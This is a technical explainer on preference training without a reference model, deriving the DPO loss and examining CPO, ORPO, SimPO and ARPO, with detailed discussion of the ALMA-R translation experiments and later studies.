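# Preference training without a reference model: CPO, ORPO and SimPO

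## Preference pairs, the reference model and the KL anchor

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. This stage follows pretraining, where the model learns to continue text from a large corpus, and usually also a round of training on good example answers. A popular method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO needs two copies of the model. It trains one and keeps the other, called the reference model, frozen. At every step, the training loss compares the two.

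Between January and May 2024, three papers proposed leaving out the reference model. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced CPO for machine translation. *ORPO* (2024), short for odds ratio preference optimization, combined preference training with the training on example answers that normally precedes it. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), short for simple preference optimization, scored each response by its average log-probability per token. All three methods save the memory and computing time that a second model requires. Whether they also lose something depends on what the reference model contributed, much of which can be seen in the mathematics of DPO.

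### Log-probabilities, fine-tuning and pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Such products are tiny, so practitioners take (natural) logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

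log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_i log π_θ(y_i | x, y_1 … y_(i−1))

Here x is the prompt, y the response and y_i its i-th token. The model being trained, usually called the policy, is π_θ, and θ is its adjustable weights. A probability never exceeds 1, so every term in the sum is zero or negative.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to minimize the loss −log π_θ(y|x) for each one, which raises the probability of response y given prompt x. This loss has no term for bad responses, whereas a preference pair includes both a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l to the same prompt x (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). A person or a program can judge which response is better. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had a model write four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings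 and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. In another, they used a public set of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two replies and a label for the one a human preferred.

An invented pair makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that training has been under way for a short while and that the two models give these values:

| | Tokens | Policy log-probability | Policy average per token | Reference log-probability |
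|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 20 | −24 | −1.2 | −26 |
| Dispreferred response | 10 | −10 | −1.0 | −11 |

An average log-probability of −1.2 per token corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.30, and −1.0 to about 0.37. The policy therefore gives the worse response slightly more probability per token.

### From preferences to the RLHF objective

Learning from pairs requires some assumption about how quality turns into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward r(x,y), and sets the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l at

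p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both leaves these probabilities unchanged, a property DPO depends on.

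*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, lists two common ways that real judges violate the Bradley-Terry model. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different attribute decides each comparison. Annotators also differ, and pairwise choices alone cannot reveal how tastes vary across a group. These are fair objections to DPO, but SimPO uses the Bradley-Terry model too, so they give little reason to prefer a loss with a reference model over one without.

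Before DPO the standard route was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, choosing its weights so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the observed preferences the highest likelihood. They then let the policy generate responses and adjust it, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), so as to maximize

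E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The second part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π_θ and the reference model π_ref, which is normally the SFT model. It is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts probability onto responses that are rare under the reference model. The factor β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

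Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. First, the reward model was trained on responses typical of the SFT model and is accurate only near them, so its scores become unreliable when the policy moves far away. Second, the penalty preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi explain that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt, even if a minority of judges would have chosen another.

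### The steps to the DPO loss

DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. The derivation starts by dividing the RLHF objective by −β, which turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β.

Next, define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probability of every response by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1:

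π_r(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The quantity to minimize then equals KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π_r is the optimal policy. It scales each response's probability under the reference model, raising it for high-reward responses and lowering it for low-reward ones.

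This formula is of little direct use, because Z(x), the partition function, sums over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which needs r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l). Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it. What remains involves only probabilities that the two models can compute. Replacing the unknown optimum π_r with the policy π_θ, and choosing θ to make the observed preferences as likely as possible, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

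L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The quantity β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward of a response. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. Such a term does not affect preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model.

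In the example, the policy's log-probability is 2 higher than the reference's for the preferred response (−24 against −26) and 1 higher for the other (−10 against −11). With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.1. The margin is therefore 0.1 and the loss is −log σ(0.1) = 0.644, slightly below the 0.693 that every pair has at the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical. The policy narrowly ranks the pair correctly by DPO's measure but ranks it incorrectly by its average log-probability.

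### The reference model as an anchor

The reference model is nearly always a copy of the policy as it was before preference training. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), a study of fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B models, is typical. In it, both the policy and the reference start from the final SFT checkpoint, or from the base model in runs that skip SFT. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue data, so they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, to bring the reference model's output closer to the text it would score.

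The DPO loss contains no KL term. The KL penalty is used in the derivation, which describes the optimal policy, and Raheja and Pochhi point out that nothing enforces the penalty before training reaches that optimum. They offer this as the reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO. In the example pair, if both of the policy's log-probabilities fall by 10, to −34 and −20, the loss is still 0.644, although the policy is about 22,000 times less likely to write either response. The loss on a pair constrains how far the two responses move relative to each other, but does not determine which other responses gain the probability they lose.

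DPO nonetheless did well in early experiments. In the film-review task, the sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could plot reward against KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even PPO with direct access to the classifier. The model was GPT-2-large and the task was narrow, so the result supports the derivation but is weaker evidence of how far a large chat model will drift.

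### The reference model as a margin for each pair

The terms of the DPO loss can also be sorted by model instead of by response. The expression inside σ then becomes

β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ_ref,

where γ_ref = β log π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π_ref(y_l|x).

Meng and colleagues write the loss in this form, and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) uses an equivalent split. The reference model is frozen, so γ_ref is constant for each pair but varies between pairs. It acts as a threshold for the policy's own scaled difference. If the reference favours the preferred response, γ_ref is positive and the policy has to favour that response by more than the reference does. If the reference favours the other response, γ_ref is negative, and the policy can exceed the threshold while still giving the worse response more probability. This happens in the example, where γ_ref is 0.1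 × (−26 + 11) = −1.5 and the policy's scaled difference is 0.1 × (−24 + 10) = −1.4, which is higher by the margin of 0.1 found above.

γ_ref also influences how strongly each pair affects the update. In the gradient of the DPO loss, the term that raises the likelihood of y_w and lowers that of y_l is multiplied by σ of the negated margin, so pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly count for more. For the example, the factor is 0.475. Without γ_ref it would be σ(1.4), or 0.80. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. *Pre-DPO* (2025) calls the reference model a "data weight adjuster" and points out that the policy and reference usually start as the same model, which gives every pair an initial weight of 0.5, so early in training the reference does not help distinguish useful pairs from useless ones.

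Meng and colleagues see a mismatch between what DPO rewards in training and what the model will produce, because the reward depends on the reference model, which plays no part when the finished policy generates text. They trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and looked at the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. In almost half of them, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability.

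The derivation suggests a defence of DPO. Its optimum is a reweighted reference model, so a good response that started out very improbable may remain less probable than a bad one. In the example, the reference model gives y_w a log-probability 15 lower than the other response's. With β = 0.1, reversing that order takes a reward lead of more than 1.5, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that judges choose y_w at least 82% of the time. With a smaller majority, even a perfectly trained DPO policy would give y_w the lower total probability. The dispute is therefore partly about the goal, since DPO aims to shift an existing distribution towards better responses, while SimPO aims to make the better response more probable per token.

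One experiment bears on whether the margin has a practical effect. Meng and colleagues added a fixed extra margin to DPO and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline, and a statistical adjustment removes the advantage of long answers. The win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.2% on a Mistral 7B model that they had fine-tuned themselves, and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% on the publicly released instruction-tuned version. They argue that the extra margin didn't help because DPO already has one in γ_ref. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the extra margin could have failed to help for other reasons.

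*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) gives the reference model a more modest role. Its experiments combined several reference models under various weighting schemes, and DPO with a single reference beat all but one of the combinations, almost regardless of which model served as the reference. The paper suggests that the reference mainly keeps the output grammatical and regular, while most of the training signal comes from the preference data. If so, a safeguard that needs less compute might work as well. But the experiments compared one reference with several, so they don't show what happens without a reference.

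### Why length becomes a problem

Every token adds a negative term to a response's log-probability, so longer responses have lower totals. If two equally fluent responses average −1.1 per token, one with 20 tokens totals −22 and one with 10 tokens totals −11, a gap due only to length. A loss that compared raw totals would score the longer response much lower. If the longer response is the preferred one, training has to inflate its token probabilities to make up the difference. Meng and colleagues warn that this overcompensation raises the risk of degeneration into long, repetitive text.

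DPO avoids much of this because the reference model's total is a sum over the same tokens. Subtracting it turns the example's −24 and −10 into +2 and +1. Meng and colleagues measured the effect on held-out responses, using the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability under the trained model. The correlation was 0.82 for a loss with neither a reference model nor length normalization (division by the number of tokens), 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. They caution that the correlation doesn't reliably predict the length of a model's own answers, since their DPO models wrote answers about as long as their SimPO models did, or slightly shorter.

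The correction is partial because the log-ratio between policy and reference is itself a sum over tokens. In the example, the policy has gained 0.1 per token on both responses, which adds up to 2 for the 20-token preferred response and 1 for the 10-token dispreferred one. DPO's margin is positive only because the preferred response is longer, and dividing each log-ratio by length would make the margin zero. When Meng and colleagues tried that division on real data, it raised DPO's win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on the Mistral model they had fine-tuned, where the preference data had a strong length bias. On the instruction-tuned version, where preferred and dispreferred responses had similar lengths, it lowered the win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%.

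Dropping the reference model sets γ_ref to zero for every pair, as would a reference that gave all responses the same probability. It also removes the subtraction that offset length. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, therefore treat length normalization as necessary for SimPO, and its fixed target margin as a substitute for the margin that varied from pair to pair. ORPO also uses average log-probabilities, while CPO uses summed log-probabilities without normalizing for length. Both CPO and ORPO include an SFT term, the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response.

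| Objective | Reference model | SFT term | Length normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | No | Yes | No |
| ORPO | No | Yes | Yes |
| SimPO | No | No | Yes |

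## Contrastive preference optimization and the ALMA-R translation model

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) grew out of work on the translation system ALMA. ALMA's developers trained Meta's Llama 2 language model further on large amounts of non-English text, then fine-tuned it on a small set of human translations. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3.5 but still trailed GPT-4 and the winning entries at WMT, an annual machine translation competition. In January 2024, Haoran Xu, who had helped build ALMA, and seven colleagues from Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft released *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, which proposed a way to close the gap.

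Xu and colleagues saw two limits in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model that learns by imitating human translations can't be expected to get much better than those translations, and SFT gives it no examples of what to avoid. CPO instead trains on pairs of translations, and the better one in each pair is often machine-generated.

### How human translations compare with machine output

In machine translation, a "reference" is a human translation of a sentence, unrelated to DPO's reference model. Xu and colleagues wanted to know how good these references are. They took 2,009 sentences per language from FLORES-200, a multilingual collection that ALMA's developers had already used in part for training, and paired English with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. GPT-4 and ALMA-13B-LoRA, the best 13-billion-parameter ALMA model, translated the sentences in both directions.

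Two neural networks with about 10 billion parameters each, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then graded every version. Both estimate quality from the source sentence and the translation alone, so they can grade the human version on the same terms as the others. KIWI-XXL gave these averages:

| | Score, into English | Beats human version | Score, from English | Beats human version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human version | 85.31 | – | 87.85 | – |
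| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 88.33 | 73.24% | 85.62 | 42.15% |
| GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79.43% | 87.30 | 49.13% |

On XCOMET, the models' average lead over the human translations into English was larger, at 3.86 points for ALMA and 5.84 for GPT-4, but they scored higher in fewer individual comparisons. ALMA's translation scored higher than the human one in 60.17% of cases into English and 35.46% from English.

The two directions differ partly because of how FLORES-200 was built. Professionals translated English sentences from Wikimedia sites into the other languages, so the human version "into English" is really the original text. This affects Xu and colleagues' example of a flawed human translation. The English sentence reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", while the Chinese version identifies the CEP as Haiti's provisional electoral council. ALMA and GPT-4, translating from the Chinese, both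 included the council's name. Xu and colleagues count the missing name as an omission in the English, but the Chinese translator more likely added it.

Which side caused the mismatch hardly matters for training, because an English sentence that lacks information present in the Chinese is a poor target for a model learning to translate Chinese. There is less support for the more general claim that models now translate better than people. In translation from English, where the human versions are actual translations, the human versions had the highest average score on both metrics, although each machine system still scored higher than the human translation in 35% to 49% of individual cases.

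### From three candidates to a preference pair

Xu and colleagues built their training data from the same sentences. Each source sentence had three candidate translations, one from a human, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA. The researchers scored each candidate with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET and averaged the two scores. They used the candidate with the highest average as the preferred response y_w and the one with the lowest as the dispreferred response y_l, and discarded the third. For instance, if the averages were 93 for GPT-4, 90 for ALMA and 86 for the human version, GPT-4's translation would be y_w and the human one would be y_l.

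About 2,000 sentences in each of ten translation directions gave roughly 20,000 pairs. The human translation ranked first in only 17% of the German pairs and 27% of the Czech ones, with the other languages in between. ALMA's output ranked first in 31% to 46% of pairs, depending on the language. Even the dispreferred translation was often good, which Xu and colleagues intended because they wanted the model to learn the difference between an adequate translation and an excellent one.

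They also added a smaller set of pairs with human labels. Google Translate and GPT-4 each translated about 1,050 English sentences into German and a similar number into Chinese, and people chose the better version. The researchers left out ties, which made up 19% of the German cases and 27% of the Chinese ones. Adding these pairs barely changed the final model's average KIWI-XXL score for translation from English, which was 85.75 without them and 85.74 with them. The results below therefore depend almost entirely on pairs selected by automatic metrics.

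### The two terms of the CPO loss

For one pair, the CPO loss is

L_CPO = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) ) − log π_θ(y_w|x)

The first part, the preference term, is the DPO loss without the reference model's probabilities. Xu and colleagues obtain it by replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution, a step they defend with a theorem about an upper bound on the DPO loss.

The second part is the SFT term. Xu and colleagues derive it from the constraint that the policy must stay within a small KL divergence of an ideal policy that produces the preferred translations. They turn this constraint into a penalty with a weight of 1 and assume that the ideal policy assigns y_w a probability of 1, which reduces the KL divergence to −log π_θ(y_w|x), the ordinary SFT loss. This term keeps the policy close to the preferred data, whereas the KL penalty behind DPO keeps it close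 to the starting model. Nothing in the CPO loss directly protects abilities that the preference data don't use, such as answering questions.

In the example pair from the previous section, the policy's total log-probabilities were −24 for the preferred response and −10 for the other. At β = 0.1, this gives a preference margin of −1.4 and a preference term of −log σ(−1.4) = 1.620. DPO's loss on this pair was only 0.644, because the reference model favoured the worse response by even more than the policy did. CPO's preference term does not include that improvement over the reference model and depends only on the policy's current log-probabilities, which still rank the worse response higher.

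As with DPO, a fall of 10 in both log-probabilities leaves the preference term unchanged. But the SFT term rises from 24 to 34, so the total loss now penalizes the fall. The preference term can also shrink without the model becoming more likely to write the good response. Lowering the log-probability of y_l from −10 to −34 while y_w stays the same would cut the preference term to 0.313 but leave the SFT term at 24.

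The preference term compares total log-probabilities, so it keeps the bias against longer responses. The example, with 20 tokens against 10, exaggerates the problem for translation, where competing versions of a sentence usually have similar lengths. In chat data, the difference in length can be much larger.

The balance between the two terms depends on whether the SFT term is summed or averaged over tokens. The published formula uses the total log-probability of y_w, which makes the SFT term 24 in the example. TRL, a widely used library for training language models, added CPO in March 2024. Its documentation page, Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, lists summed log-probabilities as the default for scoring responses, but describes the SFT term as a "mean" negative log-likelihood without stating what the mean covers. The trainer computes this term with a cross-entropy function, and PyTorch's version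 averages over tokens by default, so the mean is most likely over tokens. That would make the SFT term 1.2 in the example.

Whether the SFT term is summed or averaged over tokens has a large effect on what the model learns. On the example pair, the preference term pushes the log-probability of y_w up with a strength of 0.08, which is β times σ(1.4). A summed SFT term adds a push of 1, more than twelve times as strong. A token-averaged one adds 1/20, or 0.05, which is weaker than the preference term. With the summed term, CPO would be mostly supervised fine-tuning with a modest correction from the pairs, while the averaged term brings it closer to an equal mixture.

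### Training and results

Xu and colleagues applied CPO to ALMA-13B-LoRA and named the result ALMA-13B-R (ALMA-R for short). They trained only the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) weights, which are small matrices added to the frozen original weights. These matrices have 12 million parameters, or 0.1% of the model. With β set to 0.1, they trained one model on all ten translation directions in a single pass over the data, which comes to about 170 updates at 128 pairs per batch. Training so few parameters for so few updates limits how far a model can drift under any loss, so ALMA-R is a mild test of training without a reference model.

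The main test used sentences from the 2021 WMT competition for Icelandic and from 2022 for the other four languages. Xu and colleagues trained the SFT and DPO models in the table from the same starting point, and the SFT run used only the preferred translations. The scores are averages over the five languages:

| | KIWI-XXL, from English | XCOMET, from English | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English |
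|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human version | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |
| WMT winners | 84.81 | 93.78 | 81.19 | 87.13 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| + SFT | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| + DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| + DPO with an SFT term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| + CPO (ALMA-13B-R) | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

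For translation from English, CPO raised the KIWI-XXL score from 82.66 to 85.74, above both GPT-4 and the competition winners. SFT on the preferred translations gave 82.42 and DPO gave 82.07, both below the starting score. For translation into English, the KIWI-XXL gain was smaller, and ALMA-R scored just below GPT-4. CPO also raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter ALMA translating from English, from 80.80 to 83.34. On sentences from the 2023 competition, covering six directions, CPO raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 76.00 to 78.97, compared with 77.72 for that year's winners.

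To judge which of these differences matter, Xu and colleagues used published estimates of how often a score difference of a given size agrees with human judgement about which system is better. On KIWI-XXL, a difference of 1.24 points agrees about 80% of the time, and a difference of 2.08 about 90%. CPO's gain of 3.08 when translating from English is well above both, while its gain of 0.93 into English corresponds to somewhat less than 75% agreement. DPO's loss of 0.59 from English corresponds to about 65%, and the SFT model's loss of 0.24 to about 55%, barely above chance. The scores are therefore weak evidence that SFT and DPO made translation from English worse, but better evidence that they didn't improve it.

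### Which parts of the method mattered

CPO drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term, and the main comparison between the two methods changes both at once. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues separate the two changes by adding the same SFT term to DPO while keeping its reference model. For translation from English, this raised DPO's KIWI-XXL score from 82.07 to 84.74, closing 2.67 points of the 3.67-point gap between DPO and CPO. For translation into English, it closed nearly the whole gap.

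Most of CPO's advantage over DPO in these experiments therefore came from the SFT term. Xu and colleagues similarly write that the original DPO loss lacks a term to steer the model towards the preferred data. Removing the reference model did no visible harm, and CPO still led by 1.00 point on KIWI-XXL when translating from English. That lead is less certain because the paper reports results for only one value of β, 0.1, which has a different effect in the two losses. DPO might have done better with another value.

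The preference term also contributed. When Xu and colleagues retrained the model with only one of the two terms, both versions scored lower than the model trained with the full loss. The table's SFT row shows the version trained with only the SFT term. On KIWI-XXL, it trails CPO by 3.32 points when translating from English but by only 0.44 when translating into English, where imitating the preferred translations was already fairly effective.

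A second ablation may help explain the difference. Xu and colleagues removed either ALMA's or GPT-4's translations from the candidates and trained again. Removing GPT-4's translations hurt performance most when translating into English, while removing ALMA's hurt it most when translating from English. ALMA had the lowest average score of the three candidates from English, so its output probably often served as the dispreferred response there. Training would then have contrasted the model's own typical mistakes with a better version. Into English, GPT-4's translations scored highest, so they would have been useful examples to imitate.

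The quality of the dispreferred translations also mattered. Xu and colleagues replaced each one with a damaged copy of the preferred translation, deleting words with a probability of 0.15 and swapping neighbouring words with a probability of 0.3. For translation from English, the KIWI-XXL score dropped from 85.74 to 83.13, so only 0.47 of CPO's 3.08-point gain remained. For translation into English, the score was 82.18, close to the 81.99 from SFT alone.

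The preference term's gradient probably explains this. As in DPO, the term gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. A competent translation model already assigns scrambled sentences a very low probability. Suppose it gives the good translation a log-probability of −24 and the scrambled copy −60. The margin is then 3.6, and the factor that multiplies the pair's gradient is about 0.03, compared with 0.80 for the example pair. The model therefore learns little from such pairs, and most of the training signal comes from the SFT term.

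### When the metrics that chose the data also grade the result

Xu and colleagues used the same two metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, to determine which translations counted as better and to measure their main results. A model trained on these preferences could learn to write whatever the metrics score highly, including things that a human reader would not value. Xu and colleagues tested for this in several ways.

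They first rebuilt the preference data with each metric on its own and trained two more models. If a model were exploiting quirks of one metric, its gain should have been smaller on the other. In translation from English, the model trained on KIWI-XXL data scored 85.87 on KIWI-XXL and the one trained on XCOMET data scored 85.43, up from 82.66 before CPO. On XCOMET, the two models scored 93.97 and 94.09, up from 92.76. Each model did slightly better on the metric used to build its data, but only by 0.44 points on KIWI-XXL and 0.12 on XCOMET. The gain therefore probably didn't come from quirks of one metric, though both metrics belong to the COMET family and could have the same flaws.

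For that reason Xu and colleagues also used BLEURT-20, a neural metric outside the COMET family that compares a translation with a human one. ALMA-R's BLEURT score rose from 75.02 to 76.04 for translation out of English and from 73.96 to 74.79 for translation into English. A gain on a metric not used to select the data is better evidence of improvement, although two neural metrics can still give higher scores for the same superficial features.

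CPO did worse, however, on BLEU, the field's traditional metric, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the human version. For translation from English, CPO lowered the average BLEU score from 31.87 to 27.03, while SFT and DPO each lowered it by only about one point. By the same published estimates that Xu and colleagues used for KIWI-XXL, a BLEU difference of 3.35 points matches human judgement about 85% of the time, and CPO's drop was 4.84 points. The score on COMET-22, a neural metric that also uses the human version, rose from 87.00 to 87.74.

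Xu and colleagues reply that BLEU is a poor guide to strong systems because it penalizes good translations that use different words from the human version. They cite the competition winner for Czech to English. It scored 64.14 on BLEU, 17 points above GPT-4, but scored lower than GPT-4 on KIWI-XXL, XCOMET and a third metric that doesn't use the human version. Their preference data also make some drop in BLEU likely, because the human version usually wasn't the preferred one. The low BLEU score shows that ALMA-R's wording moved further from that of human translators, but not whether the new wording is better or merely suits the neural metrics.

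Another of their arguments is weaker. They argue that exploiting the metrics can't be easy, since SFT and DPO failed to raise the metrics' scores with the same data, and that CPO's gains are therefore unlikely to come from exploitation. But SFT did raise scores for translation into English, taking XCOMET from 86.74 to 88.40. A method that learns more from the pairs could also learn more of the metrics' biases.

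The most direct evidence comes from a human evaluation. Xu and colleagues drew 400 sentences from the Chinese-to-English test set and asked four bilingual speakers to rate translations by ALMA-13B-LoRA and ALMA-13B-R, with 100 sentences for each speaker. The two translations appeared in random order so that raters couldn't tell which model had written which. On a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), ALMA-13B-LoRA averaged 4.86 and ALMA-13B-R averaged 5.16. Raters scored both translations equally in 40.3% of cases, preferred ALMA-13B-R's in 37.5% and preferred ALMA-13B-LoRA's in 22.2%. The difference, about 150 sentences to 89, is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of sentences.

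These ratings are good evidence that CPO improves the translations and not just the metric scores, at least for Chinese to English. They are weaker evidence of how much it improves other directions, because Chinese to English had by far the largest KIWI-XXL gain of the five directions into English (2.76 points, against at most 0.78 for the others), though not the largest XCOMET gain. Only one person rated each sentence, so the study can't measure agreement between raters. It also didn't cover translation from English, where the average KIWI-XXL gain was largest and BLEU fell most. The raters saw no output from GPT-4, the SFT and DPO models or the competition winners, so only automatic metrics support the claim that ALMA-R matches GPT-4.

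## Translation systems trained with CPO since ALMA-R

ALMA-R left open whether CPO would work as well on other preference data, and whether the model's lower word overlap with human translations was harmless. Two studies from autumn 2024 bear on these questions. One kept the ALMA-R recipe but varied the preference pairs. The other extended the system to 50 languages and found that CPO could damage good wording along with bad.

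### The same recipe with different pairs

In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) used the same starting model (ALMA-13B-LoRA), source sentences, code and β (0.1) as the CPO paper. They selected each set of preference pairs with a single metric, usually XCOMET, then trained one model on the pairs with CPO and another with SFT on the preferred translations alone. They had all the models translate the 2022 WMT test set and scored the output with XCOMET, KIWI-XXL and chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the human version.

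| | XCOMET, from English | KIWI-XXL, from English | chrF, from English | XCOMET, into English | chrF, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 | 87.80 | 58.53 |
| SFT, standard candidates | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 | 89.13 | 59.82 |
| CPO, standard candidates | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 | 89.95 | 59.83 |
| CPO, no human versions | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 | 89.91 | 60.59 |
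| SFT, human version always preferred | 92.35 | 81.94 | 50.12 | 88.04 | 57.73 |
| CPO, human version always preferred | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 | 81.95 | 48.75 |

The "standard candidates" are the three translations used for ALMA-R: one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. With these, CPO again beat SFT on both neural metrics. For translation from English, CPO also lowered chrF by 1.80 points, while SFT on the same preferred translations raised it, so training against the dispreferred translations must have caused the drop.

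The preference data was partly responsible for the drop in chrF. Measured against the human translations, the dispreferred translations averaged 78.48 chrF and the preferred ones 75.95, so the model was learning to move slightly away from human wording. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed the human translations from the candidates, chrF rose above its starting value, but the gain on KIWI-XXL shrank from 2.43 points to 0.80.

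That cannot be the whole explanation, because CPO lowered chrF by almost 10 points and XCOMET by about 5 even when the human version was always preferred. That preference should have pulled the model back towards human wording. Scores also fell when the pairs were chosen by chrF, which always preferred the human version because it scores 100 against itself. With these pairs, CPO cut XCOMET for translation into English from 87.80 to 78.51, while SFT on the preferred translations left it almost unchanged at 87.61.

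The code probably averages CPO's SFT term over tokens. CPO and SFT produced very different models here, and a summed term would have kept them close.

### How rejecting one translation can damage another

In *X-ALMA*, CPO's first author Haoran Xu and colleagues (Xu, Murray and colleagues, 2024) trained a successor to ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter model with added modules for eight groups of languages. They didn't use metrics to choose the preference pairs, because they would later use the same metrics to evaluate the model. Instead, they took the human translation as the preferred response and the model's own output as the dispreferred one. For widely used languages, they added pairs in which GPT-4o's revision of that output was preferred.

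Two translations of one sentence often differ by only a few words. Suppose that a pair consists of these:

- Preferred: "The committee will publish its report on Friday."
- Dispreferred: "The committee will print its report on Friday."

Only the verb is wrong in the second sentence, but CPO's preference term scores whole sentences. It pushes the probability of the first sentence up and that of the second down. The two pushes cancel exactly for "The committee will", because the model predicts those words from identical text. They cancel only approximately after the verb, because the preceding text then differs by a word. Training can also widen the gap between the sentences while making both less likely, and the model may then become less likely to write "its report on Friday" in either version.

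Xu and colleagues call this over-rejection. They argue that it shifts the model's style away from the preferred data, mostly producing acceptable paraphrases but sometimes errors. Small datasets like ALMA-R's make it worse, because the model can overfit to minor or mislabelled differences.

To show how similar the two translations in each pair are, they compared the translations' log-probabilities. The difference was at most 20 in 80% of the pairs. The equivalent figure was about 300 for pairs of answers to open-ended questions, built in the same way. Length probably explains some of that contrast, since answers to open-ended questions tend to be longer than one sentence.

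### Weakening the rejection of similar translations

Their remedy, adaptive-rejection preference optimization (ARPO), adds a factor τ to the CPO loss:

L_ARPO = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − τ β log π_θ(y_l|x) ) − log π_θ(y_w|x)

τ = min(e^(ηz) − 1, 1), where z = | log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π_θ(y_l|x)/|y_l| |

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, so z is the difference between the two average log-probabilities. When the averages are equal, τ is 0 and the dispreferred translation has no effect. Xu and colleagues set η to 1.5, so once the averages differ by about 0.46, τ reaches 1 and the loss is ordinary CPO again.

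Suppose each sentence about the committee has nine tokens, and the model gives the preferred sentence a log-probability of −9.0 and the other −9.9. The averages per token are −1.0 and −1.1, so τ is 0.16. With β = 0.1, CPO's preference term pushes the preferred sentence up and the other down with equal strength, 0.048. If we treat τ as fixed, ARPO pushes the preferred sentence up with a strength of 0.068 and the other down with only 0.011. The shared words therefore get a net push upwards under ARPO, which comes close to SFT on the preferred translation for such pairs.

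One weakness is that z compares the average log-probabilities the model assigns to the two translations rather than their wording. A fluent mistranslation can have the same average log-probability as a correct translation that is worded quite differently. ARPO would then ignore the mistranslation, even though it is a useful training example.

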